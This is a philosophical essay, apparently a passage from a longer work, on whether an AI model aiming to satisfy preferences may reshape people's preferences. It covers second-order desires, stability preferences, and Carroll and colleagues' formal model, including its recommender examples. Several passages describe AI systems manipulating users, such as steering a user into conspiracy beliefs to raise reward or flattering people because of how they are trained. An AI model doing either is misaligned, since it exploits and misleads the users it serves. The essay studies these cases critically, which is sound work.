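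Knobe's explanation is that people attribute to someone's true self whichever desires they themselves consider good. To isolate the effect of second-order desires, he uses a case in which neither option seems better. Sandra, a student, feels drawn to one major and stays up at night reading about it, but she wishes she could stop because, on reflection, she thinks she should study another. Most people think her true self lies in the urge rather than in her considered judgement.

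Knobe gives no sample sizes in this account, and people who judge Sandra this way might judge themselves differently. Even if Knobe is right, an AI that aims to satisfy people's preferences can still count their second-order preferences, whether or not those belong to anyone's true self. But his argument affects how we should interpret the pill studies, in which many participants refused pills because they were afraid of changing who they fundamentally were. If people think of who they fundamentally are as the good part of themselves, these refusals may express a wish not to change for the worse.

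### What people say about influence by AI

No survey or experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask people directly whether an AI system or a recommendation feed may change what they want. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limits on how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, and call these limits "meta-preferences". They justify the limits with general facts about how preferences work and with failures such as manipulation. Those may be good reasons to limit an AI, but they don't show that people hold these meta-preferences.

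The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on political campaigning, reported in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*. In early 2026, they asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in the United Kingdom to name an issue that mattered to them. Each participant then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue. The campaign aimed either to inform people or to persuade them, and used either human campaigners or an AI chatbot.

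On seven-point scales, participants rated persuasion as a greater threat to their freedom than information, by 0.87 points in the US and 0.79 in the UK. They also rated persuasion at least half a point less acceptable. Using a chatbot instead of a person lowered acceptability by more than half a point, but raised the perceived threat by only 0.19 points in the US and 0.27 in the UK. It did not significantly change people's willingness to take part.

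Combining these effects with the averages gives rough ratings for persuasion by a chatbot. Acceptability is about 3.1 in both countries, where 4 is the midpoint, and threat to freedom is about 4.1 in the US and 4.3 in the UK. So participants on average disapproved, but didn't feel very threatened. The campaigns were open about what they were doing, so a wish for no hidden change can't explain the disapproval. However, every campaign took a position that the participant opposed, so people who mind being changed by others and people who mind being changed for the worse would both have disapproved.

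Some people bring up influence without prompting. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed an earlier survey in which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in their own words how an AI should behave. Eighteen per cent opposed an AI that influences users, more than opposed any other trait, and 1% asked for one. Several wanted the AI to "leave the decision to the human". However, the category also covered complaints about biased answers, and two people who coded the same answers agreed only moderately. The other 81% didn't mention the subject, so their answers don't show whether they would mind.

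Other people want an AI to help change them. In December 2025, 80,508 users of Claude gave interviews for Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Of these, 13.7% hoped mainly for personal transformation, with AI as a guide, coach or support. One respondent in Hungary wanted to copy an AI's emotional intelligence and become a better person. But 21.9% worried about losing autonomy, and a student in Japan felt that even the answer they had just given was not their own opinion. The two percentages aren't comparable, because Anthropic counted one main hope per person but any number of worries. The respondents had chosen to use Claude and to talk about it, so they probably like AI more than most people do.

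Evidence about recommendation feeds is even more limited. Of the 19 users in *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), 12 felt they had little control over their feeds, and nine had tried to train the feeds by deliberately changing what they engaged with. Four liked "discovering unknown needs", which could mean finding out what they already wanted or coming to want something new.

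Larger surveys have used vaguer questions. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) asked Americans how dealing with language models would change human beings by 2035, including what they value. A quarter expected changes mostly for the worse, 9% mostly for the better, and 41% a fairly even mix. These are predictions, and people who dread the changes they expect may not object to change itself. Pew Research Center (2025) found that most Americans want more control over how AI is used in their lives, but they may have been thinking of privacy or work rather than their preferences.

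Hidden influence probably draws the strongest objections, but no survey in this group tests this. People may not notice it, as *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) warns, and then they can't complain about it. An experiment in which researchers secretly used AI bots on Reddit, a discussion site, caused an outcry in 2025. According to Improve the News' *Reddit Threatens Legal Action Over Secret AI Bot Experiment*, defenders argued that people behave differently if they know someone is trying to persuade them, while critics called the deception a violation of research ethics. This is only an anecdote, and some of the anger was about researchers experimenting on people without their consent.

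### Which attitude would a ban rest on?

Most people probably don't want their preferences to stay exactly as they are, at least if their preferences are anything like their personality traits. The narrower claim, that people don't want others to change their preferences, is probably true of some. Many of those who brought up influence unprompted may feel this way. But nobody has shown that most people do, and those who want an AI as a coach would have reason to oppose a ban that made no exception for changes they had asked for.

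A wish not to change for the worse fits nearly all the results. It would explain why people want more of the traits they admire but dislike a campaign for the other side. It fits so many results partly because it is a weak wish, and many people who have it may also want something stronger. If Knobe is right, by "worse" they mean something closer to "bad" than to "worse by my present preferences", and an error theorist would have to treat that as one more fact about what they prefer.

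Researchers could find out by asking about the third case in the table, a hidden change that the person would now welcome. Suppose the assistant could secretly make Ada enjoy practising scales, which she has always wished she enjoyed. If she still objected, she would want more than protection from changes for the worse. Researchers could also ask about changes that an AI foresees but doesn't intend, since the persuasion experiment covered only deliberate attempts.

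For now, the best-supported attitude justifies only a narrow ban. It would stop the assistant from replacing Ada's interest in the violin with an interest in videos, but it would still let an AI change people a great deal without telling them, as long as they would welcome the result by their current preferences.

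## Can a preference about preferences outweigh or veto the others?

Suppose Ada does have a stability preference, meaning she wants nobody to change what she wants. Her assistant aims to satisfy preferences, so it has to count this one. But it can count a preference and still act against it, as it must whenever two preferences conflict. The sixth premise of the internal argument therefore holds only if the stability preference outweighs what Ada would gain from the change or works as a veto.

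### The price of changing Ada

The violin plan scored 60 and the video plan 90, neither of them counting Ada's stability preference. Let *w* be the weight of that preference, meaning the number of points it is worth to her, on the same scale, that her preferences stay as they are. Leaving them alone now scores 60 + *w*, and the total may go above 100. (This assumes that the assistant counts the wish Ada has in January, even if she no longer has it in December.) The assistant will leave her alone only if

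60 + *w* > 90,

so *w* must be more than 30. If *w* is 20, the assistant will change her. It has taken her objection into account and calculated that she will be 10 points better off if it goes ahead.

The threshold of 30 is the gap between the two plans' scores, so it changes when either score does and doesn't depend on how much Ada minds. An assistant that gets better at choosing clips might raise the video plan to 98, and then *w* must exceed 38. If Ada's teacher also moves away and the violin plan drops to 45, *w* must exceed 53. People who want something difficult are the most exposed. For a man whose evenings of birdwatching already score 88, a stability preference worth only 3 points is enough to outweigh the advantage of a 90-point alternative.

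If the scores without *w* could never pass 100 and the violin plan scored 60, a weight above 40 would protect Ada from any change of this kind, and so amount to a ban. But many theories of welfare have no such ceiling. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, sets out a standard one, on which a person's welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of her satisfied desires minus the total intensity of her frustrated ones. An assistant that used this formula could make Ada like videos ten times as intensely, or give her a dozen other desires that are just as easy to satisfy. No fixed *w* would be large enough to rule this out, and gains that accumulate over the years would raise the weight needed further.

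Other people's preferences can raise the threshold too. If Ada's flat has thin walls and each of four neighbours would be 10 points better off without the violin, an assistant that serves the whole building will leave her alone only if *w* exceeds 70.

A weight large enough to prevent a complete change may still allow a partial one. Suppose *w* is 40, and Ada minds a partial change in proportion to its size. The complete switch gains 30 points and loses 40, so the assistant won't make it. But the first steps may well bring the largest gains. If moving her a third of the way gains 17 points, it loses only about 13, so the assistant will do it, and Ada will end the year playing less and watching more.

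The assistant also has to avoid double counting, so it should add a stability preference to the sum only if that preference is final. If Ada's is only derived, the 60 points for playing already cover it, and *w* should be zero.

### Are second-order preferences more one's own?

To justify a veto, we need a reason to treat Ada's stability preference differently from her other preferences. Frankfurt's account of what it is to be a person seems to offer one. He called a being without second-order volitions a wanton, because it acts on its strongest desire and doesn't care which desire that is. The unwilling addict does care, and Frankfurt thought this made his desire to stop more truly his own than the craving. If Ada's second-order volitions express who she is in the same way, an assistant that overrides them to satisfy some new taste acts against Ada herself.

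In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objected that second-order volitions are "themselves simply desires", so bringing them into a conflict only adds more competing desires. An addict might have a craving, a desire to stop, and a second-order desire that the desire to stop should win, but he might not care whether that second-order desire prevails. He would then be a wanton about his second-order desires. A third-order desire could show that he cares, but the same question would arise about that desire, and so on without end.

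Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He held that a person can end it by identifying decisively with one of his first-order desires, a commitment that "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson found this unhelpful. If a decisive commitment just means refusing to consider any further orders, the stopping point is arbitrary. If it means something more, the commitment matters rather than the order of the desire. People also usually commit themselves to courses of action rather than to desires. Ada can be committed to playing the violin without ever having thought about her desire to play it.

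In later work, Frankfurt compared stopping the regress to checking a sum. Someone who is sure of the answer can stop checking without being arbitrary, because he expects any further check to agree. Frankfurt also came to explain identification in terms of wholeheartedness. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she isn't divided about it and has no interest in changing how things stand. This answers the regress better, because being undivided is not another desire that needs endorsing.

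Wholeheartedness gives less support to the veto, because people can be wholehearted about desires of any order. If Ada loves the violin wholeheartedly but only vaguely dislikes being changed, her love of the violin has the better claim to a veto. She might also become wholehearted about her videos once the assistant had changed her. Watson (1982), in *Free Will*, makes the related point that the conditioned citizens of *Brave New World* might have perfectly effective second-order volitions.

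Watson's own proposal separates wanting from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in it. His values are the principles and ends that he would, in a cool and honest moment, put forward as defining a good life, and he judges everything else by them. A stability preference might be one of a person's values, or it might be more like the squash player's urge. Watson gives the example of a person whose upbringing has left him averse to divorce, although he sees no justification for staying married. Similarly, someone whose parents taught her that people of good character never change might recoil from any change in her tastes but, on reflection, see no reason to. Her aversion would have no better claim to a veto than a fear of spiders, though the assistant should still count it as a preference.

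This proposal is awkward for an error theorist. Watson holds that to value something is to think it good, and an error theorist who extends the theory to all value judgements thinks such thoughts are false. So he can't say that Ada's values take priority because they are correct. If he says they take priority because she wants them to, her wanting this is just another preference to add to the sum.

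### Trumping and extra force

Second-order preferences don't seem to take priority simply because they are second-order, though a defender of the veto might say they do. Suppose Nadia would rather save her bonus than spend it, but wishes she were someone who preferred spending. If second-order preferences trumped first-order ones, she should spend the bonus. But spending it needn't make her prefer spending, and it would leave her without the savings she wants.

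A milder idea is that a second-order preference adds weight to the first-order preference it favours. This is hard to believe, because it implies that a man who loves cricket and is pleased that he does has more reason to go to a match than a man who loves it just as much but has never thought about whether he should love it.

One account of instrumental rationality rejects both ideas and holds that second-order preferences are relevant only to actions that change or maintain a person's first-order preferences. Nadia's wish gives her a reason to make friends with people who enjoy their money, or to get help with her anxiety about running out of it, but no reason to spend the bonus today. On this account, second-order preferences belong in the same ranking as all the others, because outcomes can differ in what a person prefers as well as in what she has. Nadia can compare "save, and remain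 a saver" with "spend, and become a spender" just as she compares two holidays.

This account makes second-order preferences relevant to actions like preference shaping, so the assistant may not ignore Ada's. But her stability preference enters the ranking at whatever place she gives it. *w* already measures that, so the assistant still has to compare 60 + *w* with 90.

### Desires at the centre of the self

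In *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, Noggle (1999) pictures a person's desires as a web. At the centre are a few very general desires and commitments, such as to honesty or to raising a family, which support many more particular desires nearer the edge. A core desire is one that a person can't imagine losing without imagining herself as someone else. Noggle thinks second-order desires usually get their content from the core, which would explain why they seem to represent the self. He holds that when second-order and core desires diverge, the core desires make the person who she is.

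On this view, the strength of Ada's claim depends on how much of her life is built around the preference that the assistant would change. If her friendships, her working hours and her idea of a life well spent all depend on the violin, losing interest in it would be more like a religious conversion than a change of taste. Little else in her life depends on her liking for one brand of strings, so a veto that protected that preference just as firmly would be hard to defend on Noggle's grounds.

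For core desires, though, his account comes close to a veto. He argues we have to judge a person's well-being from a perspective she could occupy without losing herself. He says he couldn't identify with a version of himself who had become a neo-Nazi, so that version's desires don't determine what is good for him as he is. If the violin is central enough to Ada, the same reasoning applies to the video plan. Its 90 points measure the satisfactions of someone she can't identify with, so they don't count towards her well-being, and she needs no *w* to outweigh them.

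This protection has gaps. Noggle accepts that there is probably no sharp line between desires at the core and those at the edge, so an assistant could change minor tastes one at a time until it reached the core. He gives the desires in between more moral weight the more central they are, but other considerations can still outweigh them. Core desires can also conflict. Noggle discusses an example from the philosopher Connie Rosati, of a man who has organised his life around Ayn Rand's defence of selfishness and is lonely as a result. If friendship matters to him as deeply as his principles do, he may have to give one of them up, and he might welcome help with that.

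Noggle partly justifies giving core desires extra moral weight by appealing to the Kantian idea that persons are ends in themselves. An internal ground can't use that idea, so an error theorist would have to show that people themselves rank their core desires above the rest. Many probably do, judging by their reluctance to take pills that would alter fundamental traits. However, Knobe's work on the true self suggests that what people consider fundamental depends partly on what they think is good.

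### Does a stability preference lead to a contradiction?

Some desires about one's own desires are paradoxical. If stability preferences were among them, the assistant couldn't consistently include *w* in its sum, let alone treat the preference as a veto.

Skow describes a man who wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather and is mostly not getting them, which puts his welfare at −6. He also wants, with an intensity of 10, to be badly off, which means having a welfare below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 6 = 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 6 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied. Both cases lead to a contradiction. A shorter version, which Skow takes from the philosopher Chris Heathwood, is the desire that this very desire not be satisfied.

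One response is to deny that anyone can have such desires. Skow thinks this is a strained thing to say about a man who sits in a bar, full of self-loathing, and sincerely reports that he wants his life to go badly. Skow instead allows desires to be satisfied in degrees. Suppose that welfare runs from −20 to 20, and that the degree to which the desire to be badly off is satisfied falls in proportion from 1 (fully satisfied) at −20 to −1 (fully frustrated) at 20. The man's welfare is then −4. At that level the desire is satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 10 × 0.2 = 2 points to the −6 from his other desires, for a total of −4. A consistent answer exists whenever the degree of satisfaction varies continuously with welfare.

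Ada's stability preference doesn't need this treatment. The man's desire is about his total welfare, so satisfying it changes the total, which then affects whether the desire is satisfied. Ada's is about whether her preferences change. If they stay the same, the assistant adds *w* to her score, but the higher score doesn't affect whether they stayed the same. This holds even if the stability preference also covers itself, because whether she still has it in December is a fact about her psychology that the assistant can predict under each plan before calculating her score.

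### Can Ada ask for a veto?

None of these accounts gives every stability preference a veto. But Ada might want hers to have one. She might tell the assistant not to change her, and not to weigh that wish against anything else. An assistant that satisfies preferences would seem bound to satisfy this one too.

Whether her wish is a veto depends on what she means. She may mean that she would mind very much, in which case the assistant should raise *w*. That makes changing her preferences harder to justify but doesn't give her a veto. Or she may want the assistant to follow her wish without weighing it. Suppose this further preference is worth *v* points to her. An assistant that decides everything by adding up points can't satisfy it, because even if it leaves her alone, it does so only because the sum came out that way. Neither plan earns the *v* points, so the assistant still compares 60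 + *w* with 90, and her request for a veto doesn't change what it does.

The request can make a difference only if the assistant also chooses how it makes decisions. It could then consider a strict rule never to change Ada's preferences. Following the rule would score 60 + *w* + *v*, so the assistant would adopt it if *w* + *v* exceeded 30. The rule would still protect her if a later improvement raised the video plan's score to 98. But an assistant that foresaw the improvement would have included it in the calculation and might have rejected the rule. Ada can be sure of her veto only if the designers build the limit in from the start.

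The designers couldn't grant every such request, because people might ask for vetoes over anything. If a neighbour wanted absolute protection for his quiet evenings, the assistant might find no plan that satisfied both him and Ada. The designers could avoid most of these clashes by letting people veto only changes to their own preferences. Even then, a veto on every change would be too broad. It would stop the assistant from helping Ada learn the violin, because a year of lessons will alter her tastes.

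Risk is also a problem, because almost anything the assistant does has some small chance of changing Ada. If avoiding change had absolute priority, the assistant would have to reject a plan that was far better for her because it carried a 0.0010 probability of changing her and the alternative carried 0.0009. The designers could tell it to ignore small risks, but choosing a threshold would mean trading her stability against other things after all.

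Ada probably makes such trades herself. If she would take a well-paid job knowing that it might dull her love of music, even she gives her stability preference finite weight. She may instead object to somebody else making the trade. A veto that only requires the assistant to get her permission can meet that objection without giving the preference infinite weight. She could then agree to coaching on her own terms and refuse the clips.

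### Who owns a person's preferences?

If people can waive a right to refuse for a price, that right works like a property right. The economist David George used this idea in *Preference Pollution* (2001) to argue that markets shape people's tastes poorly because they ignore people's desires about their desires. He applied the argument to gambling, credit, entertainment and sexual behaviour. He used economists' standard definition of efficiency, under which an outcome is inefficient if someone could be better off without anyone else being worse off.

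The word "pollution" in the title suggests an analogy with a factory that produces too much smoke because it pays nothing for blowing it over a town. Similarly, a casino may give a man a taste for gambling that he would much rather not have, without having to compensate him. George (2001), in *Unpreferred Preferences*, traced the failure to the lack of any recognised property rights in a person's preferences. Without them, markets too often change people's preferences for the worse and too seldom for the better, as judged by the people themselves. George therefore doesn't need to claim that gambling is objectively bad, so an error theorist can accept this part of his argument.

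George (2014), in *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible*, recalls being puzzled that he freely chose things he would at some level rather not have chosen, and that he sometimes felt better off with fewer options. Economists took it as obvious that an extra option can't leave anyone worse off. George's explanation was that when an option disappears, the desire for it may disappear too, leaving the person with the preferences she wanted to have.

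Other economists explained such conflicts by dividing the person into a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, objected that this gives the present self no good reason to restrict a future self who would also be acting rationally. He argued that if there is one person with preferences about her preferences, a change in what she prefers can be "an unequivocal change in one's well-being".

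"Unequivocal" seems too strong. The video plan gives Ada a taste she would rather not have, and then satisfies it abundantly. Unless second-order preferences override all others, whether she is worse off depends on the size of *w*. George's argument is more convincing about cravings that give people little pleasure even when indulged. But his complaint about markets holds even if *w* is small, because a seller who pays nothing for the tastes he creates has no reason to take *w* into account.

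George also doesn't advocate stability for its own sake, since he complains that markets too seldom improve people's preferences. Ada, who has always wished she enjoyed practising scales, might welcome more shaping of that kind. George's argument supports a right to decide which changes to accept, and such a right would alter the bargaining over how Ada spends her evenings. A company that wanted her to prefer videos would have to offer her, in January, something she already wanted. The pleasure of watching videos wouldn't be enough, because she would value it highly only after the change.

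## Who judges the change, the person before it or after it?

In January, Ada would turn down a year that left her preferring videos, but in December, after such a year, she would be glad to have had it. Under the fifth premise of the internal argument, we judge the change by her January preferences, but nothing so far has justified that choice. An assistant that can change her preferences needs a *standpoint* from which to judge the change, meaning a set of preferences held at a particular time.

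### A model in which the person can change

Engineers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the AI takes an action *a* in state *s*, the world moves to a new state *s*′, and a fixed reward function scores the step. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let the person change along with the world. They add a variable θ (theta) for the person's cognitive state, including beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. A single action can move both the world and the person, from (*s*, θ) to (*s*′, θ′), so the AI can change the person's reward function. Any of these reward functions can score any step, so Ada's January reward function can score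 an evening in December, and the total depends on which function is used. The paper calls a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

In the main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a step of doing nothing turns him back. His two reward functions score the AI's choices like this:

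| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories, wouldn't want to see them even if he came to believe them. If he did become a conspiracy theorist, he would want to see them, and he would want this even for a future in which he no longer believed them.

Suppose the AI scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. If it shows him conspiracy theories from the start, the first step scores −100 and every later step scores 100, for a total of 100*H* − 200 over *H* steps. Doing nothing scores 10*H*. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps (20 against 0), but showing him conspiracy theories scores higher over three (100 against 30) and over any longer horizon. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning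 come close to following this rule, because they add up the clicks people make with whatever preferences they have at the time.

Most readers will want the AI to leave Bob alone, but they may be reacting to the conspiracy theories. The paper's appendix has a second case with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for the times when she is tired. Many people who would protect Bob would nudge Diana, but a rule based only on the numbers must treat the two cases the same. An error theorist can't justify treating them differently by saying that exercise is good and conspiracy theories are bad. He would have to find a difference in how Bob and Diana feel about being changed, which the model doesn't represent.

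### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, each based on a different standpoint or combination of standpoints. They test the objectives on several cases, including one adapted from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In that case, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

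The table shows what each objective recommends if Bob starts out as his ordinary self and Derek starts out with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose preferences score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Change him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Change him | Change him |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leave him alone | Change him |
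| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had at that step without the AI | Leave him alone | Change him |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at that step, with no look beyond it | Leave him alone | Change him |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
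| ParetoUD | All the sets he could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Final reward is the most permissive towards shaping. It ignores what the person wanted along the way, so any shaping is acceptable if the person approves at the end. In Bob's case, an AI maximizing final reward would recommend the conspiracy theories even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues compare this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers only after reading them. They think this may help explain why models trained this way flatter people.

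Initial reward protects ordinary Bob, but it would equally protect the conspiracy theorist. If Bob already believed the theories when the AI arrived, the AI would keep showing them to him, and if he stopped believing them, it would lead him back. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months wouldn't necessarily help, because once the AI has kept him in one state of mind, he may say he wants to stay in it.

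Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by following the *baseline*, the course a person's preferences would have taken without the AI. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories by himself, the AI respects that. But the AI gets no credit for helping him improve on the baseline, and it can still change people. Derek would have kept his ambition if nobody had interfered, so an AI that serves his baseline preferences pushes him into poetry.

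Myopic reward removes the AI's incentive to change Bob for the sake of later gains, since those gains don't count. But some influence brings an immediate reward. In another of the paper's cases, a misleading headline gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, and only an AI that looks further ahead has a reason to avoid it. A longer horizon would give the AI that reason, but it would also restore the incentive to change Bob.

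Only two objectives leave both men alone. Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from the baseline. ParetoUD allows a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that no other policy beats under one reward function without scoring worse under another. For Bob and Derek, only doing nothing passes. The test also counts the preferences of people who may never exist. If the video-loving Ada whom the assistant could create would rather it had done nothing than arrange violin lessons, the test rules out the lessons, even though the Ada who exists has asked for them.

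Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The fifth premise of the internal argument resembles one of these objectives, initial reward. In the table, initial reward supports the argument's conclusion for Bob but the opposite conclusion for Derek.

### Adding a preference about being changed

The model can express a wish not to be influenced only indirectly, when influence happens to score badly under one of the person's reward functions. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions evaluate transitions between reward functions. They don't develop the idea, but the simplest way to write it is to add a term to each step's score:

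R⁺_θ = R_θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + M_θ(θ_now, θ_next, *a*).

M_θ is how much a person in cognitive state θ likes or dislikes the change from θ_now to θ_next caused by action *a*. For a stability preference, M_θ is −*c* whenever the AI changes the person and zero otherwise. Because M_θ depends on the action, it can also represent a preference-change preference, with a larger penalty for hidden steering than for lessons.

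The new term can also distinguish Bob from Diana. Bob may dislike the thought of an AI turning him into someone else, so his M_θ is negative. Diana may wish she were the kind of person who got up, even while she lies on the couch hating the nudges, so hers is positive. The AI then has a reason to treat them differently, based entirely on their own preferences. This is a gain for an internal ground, because Carroll and colleagues' original model couldn't provide such a reason.

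### How large must the cost be?

Suppose ordinary Bob's stability preference adds a single cost *c* when the AI changes him. Exposure now brings 100*H* − 200 − *c*, and doing nothing still brings 10*H*. The stability preference blocks the change only if

*c* ≥ 90*H* − 200.

(If doing nothing were worth zero to ordinary Bob, the condition would be *c* ≥ 100(*H* − 2), slightly harder to meet.) Over three steps, *c* = 70 is enough. Over ten steps, *c* must be at least 700, and over a year of daily steps it must be at least 32,650, more than three hundred times Bob's dislike of one day of conspiracy theories.

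However large the cost, an AI that plans far enough ahead will still change Bob. It will do so if its horizon is longer than (200 + *c*)/90 steps, so if *c* is 1,000, it needs to plan 14 or more steps ahead. The same happens with other numbers whenever life after a change scores even slightly higher on average than life without it, because the difference accumulates for as long as the person lives, while the cost is counted only once. Carroll and colleagues prove a similar theorem for cases with two reward functions and a change that nobody can undo. If the long-run average reward after the change exceeds the best average without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will make the change, provided its horizon is long enough. Their theorem doesn't include a stability cost, but adding one wouldn't alter the result, because a single finite cost doesn't affect a long-run average.

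Parfit described a case like this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He proposes to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The drug is neither pleasant nor painful, and he will give you as much as you need. You would rather not become an addict, and you'll always regret having become one. But a theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the injection benefits you, because all the desires satisfied on those mornings outweigh the regret.

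One way to limit the total is to discount the future. If each step counts for 0.9 of the one before, the later gains have a finite sum even if the steps never end, and a penalty of 700 protects Bob forever. With a factor of 0.99, the penalty must be 8,800. A fixed penalty can therefore protect Bob, but only if his later life counts for less, and the discount factor that sets how much less has nothing to do with how he feels about being changed.

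Another way is to subtract the penalty *c* at every step while Bob remains changed. The condition becomes *c* ≥ 90 − 200/*H*, so a penalty of 90 per step is enough at any horizon. But it is hard to say who is worse off by this amount. After the first step, Bob is a conspiracy theorist and doesn't mind being one, so an AI that scores each step by his preferences at the time would have no reason to subtract anything. It can keep subtracting 90 only if it keeps judging his life by what ordinary Bob wanted. The recurring penalty works because it gives his earlier preferences authority over the later steps, which is what the fifth premise was supposed to justify.

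A defender might instead let ordinary Bob's objection grow with the AI's planning horizon. If he knew that the AI was planning for 100 steps, he could set *c* at 8,800 and block the change. Carroll and colleagues consider a similar suggestion and answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, ordinary Bob could respond, and so on without end. They add that any such sum assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which many philosophers and economists dispute. Their reply gives both Bobs equal standing to set scores, but only ordinary Bob exists when the AI chooses, and its choice determines whether the conspiracy theorist ever will.

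### Living by values one no longer holds

The extra term in the model has a philosophical precedent in Voorhoeve's *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. What he calls a person's *extended preferences* rank combinations of a situation and a set of preferences to have in it. His example is Paul, a struggling artist who could go to business school and become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve measures each combination on a scale from 0, the worst Paul can imagine, to 1, the best. As an artist, Paul rates his present life at 0.8, which means he is indifferent between that life and a lottery with a 0.8 chance of the best combination and a 0.2 chance of the worst. He rates the life of a contented banker at 0.3, but if he became that banker he would rate it at 1.

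Voorhoeve argues that neither standpoint measures Paul's welfare acceptably. If we use the preferences Paul has in each life, business school counts as an improvement from 0.8 to 1, although as an artist he thinks it would be a disaster. His interest in who he becomes then counts only if it leads to more satisfaction later. If we use the artist's preferences throughout, we go on judging the banker by values he has abandoned. If he were offered a chance to become an artist again, he would gain from accepting by the artist's standards, though he now considers his life as good as it could be.

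Averaging the person's earlier and later preferences has the faults of judging by either one alone. Suppose Paul is an artist for 30 years and a banker for ten, and we weight his preferences by how long he held them. Then evening classes in art appreciation would improve the banker's welfare even if he saw no value in them. Voorhoeve instead uses a public list of goods, such as health and time with friends, that people with very different values can recognise as good. An argument based only on an internal ground cannot use such a list.

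His problem is slightly different from the assistant's, since he wants to measure how well Paul's life is going at every point and the assistant only has to decide what to do next. A rule that always consults the person as he is at the moment of decision would leave the artist an artist and the banker a banker, and it would never impose values that the person had given up. The weakness of this rule is that it protects whatever preferences a person happens to have when somebody consults them. If a video company changed Ada last year, her new assistant will defend her liking for videos. (Voorhoeve also assumes that nobody has coerced Paul or undermined his thinking. Whether later approval counts when the shaping itself produced it is a further difficulty.)

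Derek's case shows that the rule doesn't amount to a ban even when it applies cleanly. When the decision is made, he wants above all to be a poet. If the AI judges every later step by that ambition, it should get him writing and keep him at it, even though he will go from loving the idea to disliking the life. Each step as a poet will then be worth −10 by the preferences he has at that point. Carroll and colleagues find it undesirable to keep someone permanently unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has, and they point out that an example could be constructed in which the unhappiness is arbitrarily bad.

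Derek might have a stability preference too, but it would have to compete with his greatest ambition. From the earlier standpoint, a change is judged by the preferences the person already has. If Derek understood the trade and still chose poetry, those preferences would count in favor of the shaping, just as Ada's count against it. The fifth premise therefore rules out AI preference shaping only for people who, on balance, don't want what the shaping would bring.

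### Satisfying preferences without creating them

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagines a pill that raises the same question. In his example, he is married to Sam, devoted to his family and friends, and committed to philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would immediately replace these desires with a desire only for casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would easily get these things, and over his lifetime he would be more fully satisfied than if he had refused the pill.

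On a theory that adds up satisfaction, Arneson should take the pill. John Rawls (1982) objected that such theories treat people as "bare persons", who would drop any conviction or loyalty if that promised them more satisfaction overall. Bare persons are unattractive, but that doesn't show they are making a mistake. Someone who really did want satisfaction above everything else would have no reason to refuse the pill, and an error theorist couldn't criticise him for taking it. The objection is stronger when the theory is applied to everyone else. Arneson, as he describes himself, wants Sam and philosophy, so a theory on which he should trade them for television ignores what he wants.

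*Preference-affecting views* turn this complaint into a principle. On these views, it is good to satisfy preferences, but creating preferences in order to satisfy them is neutral. They are modelled on person-affecting views in population ethics, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up in 1973. On those views, it is good to make people happy, but creating happy people is no better than not creating them. Defenders argue that satisfying a new preference can't make up for destroying an old one, just as a new person's happiness can't make up for killing someone.

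Suppose that by Ada's January preferences, the year of videos is worth 10 and the violin year is worth 60. Under the principle, the video plan's 90 points don't count in its favour, because they come from a preference that will exist only if the assistant creates it. The assistant therefore compares 60 with 10. The principle also reverses the effect of a long horizon. By ordinary Bob's preferences, conspiracy theories lose 100 points at every step, so the longer the AI plans ahead, the worse they look.

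One might object that people often care too little about their future preferences. A twenty-year-old smoker may ignore what he will want at sixty, and we think he is unfair to his older self. The defenders can reply that the smoker will want healthy lungs at sixty whether or not he smokes. Arneson, however, will have a taste for sermons only if he takes the pill, so he doesn't neglect anybody by refusing it.

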